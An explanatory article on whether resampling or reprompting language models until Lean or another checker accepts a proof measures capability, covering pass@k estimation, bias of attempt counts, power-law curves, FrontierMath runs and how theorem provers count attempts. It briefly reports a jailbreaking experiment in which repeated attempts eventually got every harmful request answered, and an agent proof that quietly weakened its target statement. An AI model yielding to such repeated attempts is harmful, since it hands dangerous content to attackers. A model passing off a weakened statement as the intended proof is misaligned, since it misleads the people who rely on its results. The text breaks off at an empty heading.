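# Whether Prompting a Language Model Until It Solves a Problem Measures Its Capability

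## What it means to prompt a model until it solves a problem

A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt. A user gives the model a problem by writing it into the prompt. The output varies from run to run, so a model that fails on a problem may solve it on a later run with nothing changed. A user who can recognise a correct solution can therefore keep running the model until one appears. Programmers do this with code, which they can test. Researchers in automated theorem proving do it on a larger scale, because software can check a proof written in a suitable language. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public theorem-proving service whose standing instruction to its model is to keep going until a proof passes verification.

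News reports usually describe such results as "the model proved the theorem". How much this shows about the model depends on what happened between the first prompt and the accepted proof.

### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This is called sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. For example, if a proof has three possible next tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, these become roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and roughly 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. A proof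 can be thousands of tokens long, and one different draw near the start may lead to an argument by induction instead of the argument by contradiction from the previous run.

Some variation remains in practice even at temperature 0, which should remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that running one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They diverged because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a result, and that order changed with the number of requests the server was handling. Once the researchers removed this dependence, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

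Because outputs vary, a single success or failure says little about the next run. The more useful quantity is the success probability, p: the chance that one attempt solves a given problem under fixed conditions. An attempt is one run of a model or agent on one problem, ending in a submission or a failure. The value of p belongs to a model and a problem together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. (Anthropic's word for an attempt is "trial".)

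### Resampling, reprompting and long agent runs

Resampling means running the same prompt again from the start, without showing the model its earlier attempts, so each attempt has the same probability p of success. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses this method. Its model writes a complete new proof each time, and a program called Lean accepts or rejects it.

Reprompting means continuing the conversation after a failure with a new message, which may contain an error report, a hint or just "try again". *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a simple version in which the model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and any error message goes back to the model. The loop stops at the first accepted proof, after 16 trials, or when the model classifies the statement as unprovable. Each try depends on the ones before it, which can help or hurt. An error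 message points to the faulty line, so the model doesn't have to work out the rest again. But *Pythagoras-Prover* notes that when the first version contains an early logical error, later corrections often inherit it, whereas a fresh start does not.

A long agent run looks from outside like one request and one answer, but it contains retries. *AIProver* (2026) uses "agent" to mean a model paired with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, manages what it remembers between steps and determines when it stops. In many systems the harness also feeds errors back to the model and starts new attempts. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher at the software-verification company describes how the coding agent Claude Code worked on proofs. The agent wrote a first version, tried to build it, read the errors, changed the proof and tried again, often ending with a correct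 proof after several rounds.

Such runs can last up to 10,000 turns in EUREKA, where a turn is one call to the model followed by any tool requests it makes. Ganguly and colleagues tested EUREKA on 2,012 entries, and the first attempt proved 83.4% of them. The harness then restarted the failures from their saved files and notes, which raised the total to 94.2%. These restarts were a form of reprompting because the saved work carried over, although no person typed a message.

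A count of attempts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each attempt contains. *CAM-Bench* (2026) reports a "Pass@32" for its Lean solver, which means that one chain of repairs succeeded within 32 turns. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) count each independent run as one attempt. A run may include 50 rounds of correction, so 32 runs could contain 1,600 candidate proofs.

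### Formal proofs and Lean

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave routine steps to the reader. A formal proof includes every step, and each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it without understanding the subject.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant built for this purpose. A user writes the theorem as a line of code and supplies a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic generates a piece of low-level proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that piece against the rules of the logic. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else. Because the kernel is separate from the tactics, it will reject an invalid proof that a faulty tactic generates.

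In Lean, stating a theorem is separate from proving it. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Lean compiles the statement, but no proof of it will ever compile because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. A proof can also be valid but prove a statement that does not mean what its author intended, which *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference treats as a separate question.

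A checker is whatever decides that an attempt succeeded. It can be Lean, an answer key, a set of unit tests, another model or a person. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong solution. Lean is close enough to sound that a prover can submit thousands of bad proofs with little risk that Lean will accept one.

Lean also rejects failed proofs quickly. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), a machine running 64 checks in parallel averaged less than 0.2 seconds of elapsed time per proof over 10,000 proofs. *AXLE* (2026) reports a median checking time of under a second for a set of competition-mathematics proofs, excluding the time Lean takes to load its mathematical library. The time spent on a failed attempt goes mostly to writing the proof. In EUREKA's successful single-agent searches, the model's computation took 86% of the time and calls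 to Lean about 9%. Even the writing can be inexpensive. At list prices for tokens, EUREKA's average cost on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, was $0.17 per problem, including all failures.

A mathematician who receives a hundred prose proofs, only one of them correct, has to read until they find it, and may accept a wrong one on the way. With Lean, the user can ignore the failed proofs because Lean rejects them. The Galois account suggests that the agent did well partly because of Lean's strictness, which people find tiresome, since every rejection came with detailed feedback.

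### A theorem with a 1% success probability

Two measures summarise how a model does on a set of problems: pass@1, the average share that a single attempt solves, and pass@k, the expected share that at least one of k independent attempts solves. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) says pass@k is popular in theorem proving because it is close to actual use, in which people generate many proofs of a theorem to find one that works. A budget is the limit on attempts, tokens, money or time allowed per problem, and k is a budget of attempts.

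Suppose a researcher picks a theorem and states it in Lean. The model has a 1% chance of proving it on each attempt, but the researcher doesn't know this. A script resamples the model until Lean accepts a proof, and each attempt costs 20 cents. The first 137 attempts fail and the 138th succeeds, which brings the total to $27.60. The researcher announces that the model proved the theorem.

The announcement is true, since the proof is valid and the model wrote all of it. But the model fails 99 times in 100, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that it can prove this theorem on request. The reader can't tell this from the proof, because a model that succeeds every time could have produced the same Lean file.

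The outcome also depended heavily on how many attempts the researcher was willing to make. For the same model and theorem, with p still at 1%, ten attempts would have had just under a 10% chance of producing any success, and the researcher would probably have reported that the model could not prove the theorem. A thousand attempts would almost certainly have produced a proof.

Suppose the researcher had tried 20 theorems, given up on 19 of them after 500 attempts each, and mentioned only the twentieth. The announcement would still be literally true, but it would omit the attempted set, which is all the problems someone tried the model on, including those it failed to solve.

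### What the announcement is about

"The model proved the theorem" can be a claim about the model alone, about the model together with its harness and budget, or about the whole process, including the person who chose the problem, wrote the prompts and decided when to stop.

A model can solve far more problems in a harness than without one. Requena and colleagues first tested several models without a harness on 100 PutnamBench problems. With 20 independent samples per problem, each model solved around 5%. They then ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the full benchmark with a larger reasoning budget and a harness that provided error reports, a notebook and library search. With one attempt of up to 50 rounds per problem, it solved 54.7%. The problem sets and reasoning budgets differed, so the harness may not account for the whole gap. But the gap is too large for "Claude Opus 4.5 on PutnamBench" to refer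 to a single score. Resources also affect scores when the harness stays the same. In an engineering article, Anthropic reports a gap of six percentage points between the most and least generous computing setups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and concludes that agents with different budgets and time limits "aren't taking the same test".

A person's contribution is harder to quantify. Knuth (2026) opens *Claude's Cycles* by reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem about splitting a certain network into three loops, each passing through every point once. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers posed the problem, told the model to record its progress after every exploration, restarted it when it stopped on errors, and repeatedly reminded it to keep records. The 31st exploration, about an hour in, produced a construction for networks of odd size. Stappers tested it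 on every odd size from 3 to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof that it always works. The model got stuck on even sizes, and Stappers ended the search. The construction was certainly Claude's, and it is fair to credit Claude with the discovery, but "solved by Claude" poorly describes the procedure someone would have to follow to get another like it.

Some announcements give part of the missing information. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of results, which Xena counted as 722 papers, and credited them to "an internal frontier model". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that the accompanying files include statistics on how many problems the company attempted.

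### Three candidate answers

Suppose someone runs a model on a problem with a particular harness and budget, and at least one attempt passes the checker. What can we infer about the model's chance of solving that problem again, or similar ones, and about how much that chance would change with a different budget?

One answer is that the success measures capability. A sound checker only accepts or rejects what the model wrote, so it contributes no mathematics. If the model had been unable to produce the proof, p would have been zero and no number of attempts would have helped. A theorem needs to be proved only once, so to a mathematician who wants the result, the 137 failures matter only for the resources they used.

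The opposing answer is that the success measures search and selection. A program could print every possible string of symbols in order of length and check each one with Lean. Given unlimited time, it would prove every theorem provable in Lean, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. On this view, the success in the 1% case also came from the retries and the checker, helped by whoever picked a problem on which the method happened to succeed.

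The string-printing program is a weaker comparison than it looks. There are about 10^533 strings of 300 characters over an alphabet of 60 symbols, and a 300-character proof is short. A model that finds a proof in a hundred or so attempts has narrowed the search more than checking alone could. The number of attempts is therefore evidence about the model, which supports the remaining answer, that a success measures capability only relative to a stated budget. Others can test and compare a claim such as "Solves this theorem within 200 attempts, in this harness, with no human hints", and the string-printing program fails that test.

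This answer implies that "more capable" may have no single meaning. For example, one model might always solve 30 problems out of 100 and never solve the other 70, while another has a 1% chance of solving each of the 100 on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 30 and the second solves one on average. With a thousand attempts per problem, the second solves nearly all of them, while the first still solves 30.

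## How the chance of success grows with the number of attempts

The effect of extra attempts on a single problem follows from short arithmetic. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Resampled attempts don't affect one another, so two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

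pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, 69 attempts have an even chance of producing at least one success, and 299 have a 95% chance. At first the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. The growth slows as the number of attempts approaches 1/p, which is 100 here, because it becomes more likely that an earlier attempt has already succeeded.

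The formula needs p to stay the same throughout. Reprompting breaks this condition, since each new message changes the text the model continues from.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded attempts

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from attempts they have run. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The obvious approach is to generate exactly k programs per problem and record whether any of them passes, but this gives noisy scores. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs for each of 164 programming problems, counted the number c that passed the unit tests, and calculated

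1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then averaged over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n recorded ones, are all failures. The formula works only when k is no larger than n.

Suppose two of 200 attempts succeed. The estimate of pass@1 is 2/200, or 1%. The estimate of pass@100 is about 75%, because the chance that 100 attempts drawn at random from the 200 include neither success is (100/200) × (99/199), or 24.9%.

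If 2 of 200 attempts succeed, the estimated p is 1%, and putting that into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a pass@100 of 63%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. If p really is 1%, the true pass@100 is 63.4%, but over many repetitions of the 200-attempt experiment the shortcut averages about 55%. This happens because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p lowers it. The estimator in their Codex paper averages exactly 63.4%. It is still very noisy on one problem and becomes useful when averaged over many. With 200 attempts at one problem, the same model would get an estimate of 0% if none succeeded, 50% after one success and 88% after three.

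The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed, even if each attempt is less likely to. When a developer tunes the temperature separately for each score, the two scores reflect different values of p, so no formula can convert one into the other.

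### Two models with the same pass@1

Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Its chance of success varied widely between problems. Chen and colleagues print three examples on which the chance of a correct program was 90%, 17% and 0.5%. If each attempt had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

Suppose one model always solves the same tenth of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. With 32 attempts per problem, the first still scores 10%, while the second scores 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. You can't distinguish the two models from a single run over the whole set, however many problems it contains. You can with a second run, because the first model solves the same problems again, while the second solves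 only about 1% of the problems both times.

Real models fall in between. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a small example. Epoch maintains FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems with answer keys, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in one run through the ChatGPT website and six in another through Epoch's own harness. It solved four problems in both runs and eight in at least one. If it had had the same 12.5% chance on every problem, it would have solved about one problem in both runs and about 11 in at least one.

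Let s be the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, taken over a set of problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − s)^k, and that it is lower whenever the problems differ in difficulty. It is lower because a failed first attempt makes it more likely that the problem is a hard one, and so that the second attempt will fail too.

Assuming that every problem has the same chance p of being solved in one run can cause large errors. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measures the share of coding problems that a model solves in all of five runs, rather than in at least one. For 16 models, predictions that used the same p for every problem were off by about 34 percentage points on average. Predictions from a statistical model of how difficulty varies across problems, fitted to only two of the five runs, were off by 2.3 points.

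### What a success on attempt N shows

Resampling a model until it solves a problem is certain to succeed if there is no limit on attempts and the chance p of success on each attempt is above zero. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. A success obtained this way therefore shows only that p is not zero.

Learning that p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is above zero tells us very little, because p is almost never zero. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would solve everything with unlimited samples. Ordinary sampling does this, though the probability is usually minute. But some software discards the least likely tokens before each draw, as Chen and colleagues did, and this can make a particular proof impossible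 to produce. Without such a cut-off, we know before the first attempt that p is above zero for any theorem with a short enough proof.

The number of attempts, N, holds the information about p, the chance of success on each attempt. The estimate 1/N is too high on average, even though the average N is 1/p. At p = 0.01, its expected value is −p ln(p)/(1 − p), or about 0.047, nearly five times p. Most of the excess comes from lucky early successes. The first attempt succeeds one time in a hundred, giving an estimate of 100%, and this case alone adds one percentage point to the average.

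No clever adjustment of 1/N removes the bias. Suppose an estimate assigns the value g(N) to a success on attempt N. Its average is the sum of g(N) × (1 − p)^(N − 1) × p over all N, and for an unbiased estimate this must equal p whatever p is. Dividing by p leaves

g(1) + g(2)(1 − p) + g(3)(1 − p)^2 + … = 1

This can hold for every p only if g(1) is 1 and all other values of g are 0. The only unbiased estimate is therefore 1 if the first attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A researcher whose first success came on attempt 138 would have to report an estimate of 0, even though that success shows p is above 0.

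N still gives some information about p. A single success on attempt 138 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any p between about 0.018% and 2.7%. That rules out a model that solves the theorem half the time. But the range covers a factor of almost 150, so the researcher would not know whether to expect the next proof after 40 attempts or after 5,000.

A better estimate requires more attempts after the first success. If the researcher continues until the second success, after M attempts in total, 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p. The share of successes in a new batch of fixed size is also an unbiased estimate.

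People also give up, which distorts the reported N. If p is 0.01% for a theorem and a researcher stops after 500 attempts, the chance of a success within that limit is just under 5%. If one comes, it is about equally likely to be on any of the 500 attempts, so a typical N is 250, which suggests a p of 0.4%, forty times the true value. Readers therefore need to know the limit to interpret N.

Retrying until success is also an inefficient way to work through a set of problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) analyses a model that retries each problem until it solves it, then moves to the next. The pass@k curve determines how many problems the model should solve within a total of t attempts. The calculation goes through each number of attempts j that the first problem could take and adds the number of problems the model should solve in the remaining t − j attempts.

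For example, suppose half of a large pool of problems have p = 50% and the other half have p = 0.1%. The easy problems take two attempts on average and the hard ones take 1,000, so if the model retries each problem until it solves it, 10,000 attempts solve about 20 problems. One attempt at each of 10,000 different problems would solve about 2,500.

### What a run of failures shows

If all n attempts at a problem fail, the estimate of p is zero, but a small p could easily produce the same result. The usual way to express this is to find the largest p that would still give n failures in a row 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

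upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n when n is large. Ten failures leave room for a p of up to 26%, 100 failures for 3%, and 500 failures for 0.6%. In the example of 20 theorems from the previous section, the researcher gave up on 19 of them after 500 attempts each. For any one of those theorems, a p of 0.5% would still be compatible with the failures, and a budget of 1,000 attempts would then have had a 99% chance of success.

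Even a very long run of failures doesn't show that p is zero. Brown and colleagues ran each of the Pythia models, a family of small open models, 10,000 times on each of a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any. For each model and problem, that puts p below about 0.03%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models failed because of a lack of code in their training data.

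### Why measured curves rise slowly

The main result of *Large Language Monkeys* was that success rates kept rising over many more attempts than people had assumed. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, solved 0.27% of a sample of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. These models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the data because few groups have published so many attempts per problem.

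Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of pass@k often followed a power law in the number of attempts, k. It was roughly a × k^b, with both constants negative, so pass@k rose towards 100% as k grew. The fit was poor on a set of problems in Lean. On many of the tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points to pass@k over much of the range.

The power law is puzzling because the formula for a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k, doesn't produce one. Each extra attempt at a problem cuts the chance that every attempt fails by the same percentage, so that chance falls exponentially. Under a power law, each further cut of the same percentage takes more additional attempts than the last. *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that if the failure rate falls as k^(−α), halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is four times as many at α = 0.5 and about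 ten times at α = 0.3.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in the Pythia data that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The slow curve appears only in the average, because the problems vary in difficulty and many have tiny values of p.

In an invented set of 400 problems, a hundred have a 10% chance of being solved on each attempt, a hundred have a 1% chance, a hundred 0.1% and a hundred 0.01%. One attempt per problem solves about 11 of the 400, ten attempts solve about 76, a hundred about 174, a thousand about 273 and ten thousand about 363. From ten attempts onward, each tenfold increase adds between 90 and 100 problems, because it makes success likely on roughly one more group. A hundred thousand attempts would solve virtually all 400, and the curve would then flatten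 because almost no unsolved problems would remain.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1) and, under mild assumptions, only if it does. For example, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). The theory also explains why one model's failure rate fell faster than any power law in an experiment on jailbreaking, where each attempt tries to make a model answer a harmful request. Every request succeeded against that model within the budget, so there was no group of very hard cases to slow the decline.

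A slowly rising curve therefore mostly reflects how difficulty varies across the benchmark for that model, and doesn't show that the model gets worse with more attempts. The curve would stop below 100% if some problems had p = 0, or a p too small for any realistic budget to solve them. *When More Sampling Hurts* describes such problems as a ceiling on the model's capability that extra sampling can't raise. However, a ceiling and a very slow rise can look the same on a graph.

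### Predicting scores at budgets nobody has run

A company may want to predict a model's score with 10,000 attempts per problem when it can run only 100. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the common method of fitting a straight line to the measured scores on logarithmic axes and extending it. The scores all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are more precise than others. The curve may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k beyond the data.

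They instead estimate the spread of difficulty directly, assuming that p varies across problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. They choose the parameters that best fit the number of successes on each problem, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the resulting curve. They also spend more of the budget on problems with the fewest successes, because whether p is 25% or 75% makes almost no difference at large k. On data with 10,000 real attempts per problem, this method predicted the measured scores much better than the earlier ones.

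However, the prediction depends on the assumed shape. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that with n attempts per problem, the pooled counts of successes determine pass@k only up to k = n. For larger k, different spreads of difficulty can fit the same counts exactly but give different scores. The two models with equal pass@1 are the simplest case, because one attempt per problem can't determine pass@2, however many problems are tested. Singh and Singh construct two spreads that produce identical counts for 64 attempts, but in one the failure rate eventually falls exponentially and in the other it falls as 1/(k + 1).

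They also measured the problem on the data that Brown and colleagues released. Even with unlimited similar problems, 16 attempts per problem would leave the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty fell to about 3% on the two mathematics examples that had been among the worst. On a set of 127 school-level word problems, the beta method underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. All but one of the problems had a p above 20%, and the exception had 13 successes in 10,000 attempts. The beta method fits a smooth curve, which is likely to miss a single very hard problem among many easy ones.

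A cautious bound requires no assumption about how success rates vary across problems. If a share q of the problems remains unsolved after n attempts each, then after a larger number of attempts k, the unsolved share should lie between q^(k/n) and q, leaving aside sampling error. For example, if half the problems are unsolved, doubling the attempts could leave anywhere from a quarter to a half unsolved.

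### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) tests whether such a curve has a ceiling. If pass@k grows with the logarithm of k, enough attempts should eventually solve the whole benchmark. Epoch ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort 32 times on each of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from hard undergraduate work to early research. In each attempt, made in Epoch's harness, the model could reason at length and run Python code before submitting one answer. Lucky guesses are rare because most answers are large integers or complicated expressions.

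| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of 290 | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the one before, whereas under logarithmic growth every doubling would have added the same amount. If the gains kept shrinking this way, doubling to 64 runs would add another half a point and further doublings would add nothing, so Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%.

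Epoch randomly chose ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each 100 more times. All 1,000 attempts failed. Epoch concluded that another hundred attempts per problem would not uncover a "gold mine" of solvable problems.

Epoch gave ten of the roughly 125 never-solved problems 100 more attempts each, and the model solved none of them. This rules out a large gain from more attempts, but ten problems is a small sample. If 30 of the 125 had been certain to be solved within 100 more attempts, a random ten would still have missed all 30 about 6% of the time, and 30 problems are a tenth of the benchmark. Problems with a very small p, the chance of success on one attempt, are harder still to exclude. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time, and says it would count such a problem as within reach. For that problem, p is 1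 in 1,024, and the model needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. If all ten problems had been like that, the model would still have solved none of them in 1,000 extra attempts 38% of the time.

The bound from Singh and Singh also indicates how much the ceiling depends on extrapolation. After 32 runs, 54% of the problems remained unsolved, so based on that number alone, the score at 64 runs could be anywhere between 46% and 71%. A score of 71% would require all the problems to be equally hard, which the table contradicts. A score near Epoch's guess is much more plausible, but it depends on the trend continuing.

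Epoch then pooled all its runs: 32 of GPT-5, 16 of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and 79 of various other models and settings. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models solved many of the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run solved. ChatGPT Agent's runs solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system in the pool that could search the web. ChatGPT Agent solved 27% of the problems with one run and 49% with 16, and its gains from additional runs were also shrinking.

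Epoch reached the 70% ceiling by adding rough allowances to the 57%. It allowed 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, assuming that these would solve different problems. It had little basis for estimating what more runs of the other models would add, so it reused ChatGPT Agent's figure of about 6 points. Epoch attributed 10 points of the remaining 30% to faulty problems and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for the models of the time. It called this part of the work guesswork.

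### Old problems and new ones in later scores

Models have since scored above all of these figures. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Epoch measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, gives OpenAI's own figure of 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. That model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier run had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

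Epoch had suggested in 2025 that such gains would mean the models had become more reliable if they came from problems that some run had already solved, and that the models could do something new if the gains came from problems that no run had solved.

Epoch AI's posts on FrontierMath Tier 4 partly show how many gains came from newly solved problems and how many from better reliability. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run in January 2026, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at some point, and the best single run had solved nine. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15: 11 of those 13, plus four new ones. Four of the six problems it added to the record therefore came from new solutions, and two from better reliability. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, only one of them for the first time, apparently with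 the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about. Ten additional runs of the standard GPT-5.4 solved one more new problem, which brought the total ever solved to 20.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. It released a revised version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists corrections to 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and the removal of 12 others. Altogether, 42% of the problems had errors.

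Some of the later rise must still come from new ability. The revised Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and models had solved all of them by September. At most 20 had been solved when GPT-5.4 came out, so at least 21 were first solved after that. Corrections could explain at most 12 of those, which leaves at least nine unchanged problems that models solved for the first time within those months.

The same calculation fails for Tiers 1–3 because 123 problems were corrected. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new version, which is about 248 of the 285 private problems. That is at least 83 more than all the pooled runs had solved in October 2025, but the corrections could in principle account for all 83. On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50%, below the 57% that the pooled runs had reached.

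The errors also make the 2025 ceiling less reliable, for which Epoch had assumed an error rate of 10%. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem is marked wrong every time, and the curve flattens just as it would if the problem were too hard. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier case on Tier 4, in which a grading fault denied GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 credit for correct answers. Some of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times each may have had similar faults, in which case more attempts would not have helped.

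## How attempts are counted in formal theorem proving

The k in pass@k is the number of attempts, not their size, which varies widely between theorem provers. An attempt is a single proof of about 19,000 tokens for one prover and an agent run of up to four days for another, but researchers report a success from either as pass@1.

### What one attempt contains

In whole-proof sampling, which *Pythagoras-Prover* uses, one attempt consists of some reasoning and one complete proof, which Lean checks once. The prompts average 285 tokens and the outputs about 18,700.

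Tree search builds a proof one tactic at a time. The model generates several tactics for the current position, Lean tries them and reports what is left to prove after each, and the software chooses which of the new positions to extend. One attempt is a whole search, including its dead ends, so describing its size takes several numbers. Requena and colleagues reproduce the January 2026 PutnamBench leaderboard, which lists the budget of the prover InternLM2.5-StepProver as "pass@2x32x600". By the usual convention, this means two searches, each extending up to 600 positions with 32 generated tactics per position, for a maximum of 38,400 tactics per problem.

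Self-correction means reprompting the model with Lean's error messages. In Goedel-Prover-V2's self-correction mode, one attempt contains up to three proofs. The first prompt is short, but the later ones include earlier work and average about 8,000 tokens.

Other provers split a theorem into lemmas and prove those separately. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system in which a planning agent lists the statements to prove and a second agent proves them one by one in Lean. When the second agent gets stuck, checking agents decide whether the statement is false or needs splitting, and the planner revises the list. For one theorem about groups, the plan began with six statements and ended with 32. One planned lemma lacked a hypothesis it needed, and another purported proof had weakened the statement it was supposed to establish. All of this, including repeated failures on the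 hardest statements, happened within one attempt.

A long agent run may have no fixed plan. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model edits a Lean file, receives the errors after every edit, searches Lean's mathematical library and submits the file once the proof appears complete. If the validator rejects the file, another model call summarises the progress, and the work continues from the summary and the current file. The model has standing instructions never to give up. An attempt normally ends when the validator accepts a proof or the money runs out. Successful attempts each used up to 1,123 summaries, lasted up to 95 active hours and produced proofs of up to 7,124 lines.

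EUREKA's developers, by contrast, counted each restart from saved work as a new attempt. Under h1's convention, the restarts would have counted as part of the first attempt, raising the first-attempt score by almost 11 percentage points.

### Which parts of an attempt raise the score

Requena and colleagues tested this by building their agent, AxProverBase, one part at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.5 and the same 100 PutnamBench problems, of which repeated sampling without a harness had solved only about 5%. The largest gain came from showing the model its last proof attempt and Lean's errors. With only its last attempt in memory, however, the agent tended to repeat older mistakes.

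Longer memory produced the second-largest gain. Showing the agent its five most recent proofs helped, but it proved about 7% more theorems, at a 20% lower total cost, when it could keep its own notes. Library and web search helped less. Compared with the version that had only error feedback, the full agent made 53% fewer errors involving non-existent names and 26% fewer syntax errors, so it had more rounds left to work on the mathematics.

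The agent's score in these tests was always pass@1, because all the rounds took place inside one attempt. The size of an attempt depends on both the number of rounds and how much the model thinks in each one. When Requena and colleagues let Opus think for 32,000 tokens per round instead of 10,000, the score rose as much as when they doubled the number of rounds, and at a lower cost.

The harness can also change which of two models looks better. In AxProverBase, 56% of the failed proofs by Google's Gemini 3 Flash stopped because Lean could not find a library file they tried to load. This error cannot occur in h1, which loads the whole library in advance. Moalla and colleagues reran both harnesses on the same 100 problems with a limit of $20 per problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer problems than Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase (18) but more in h1 (69).

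### From thousands of samples to a few long runs

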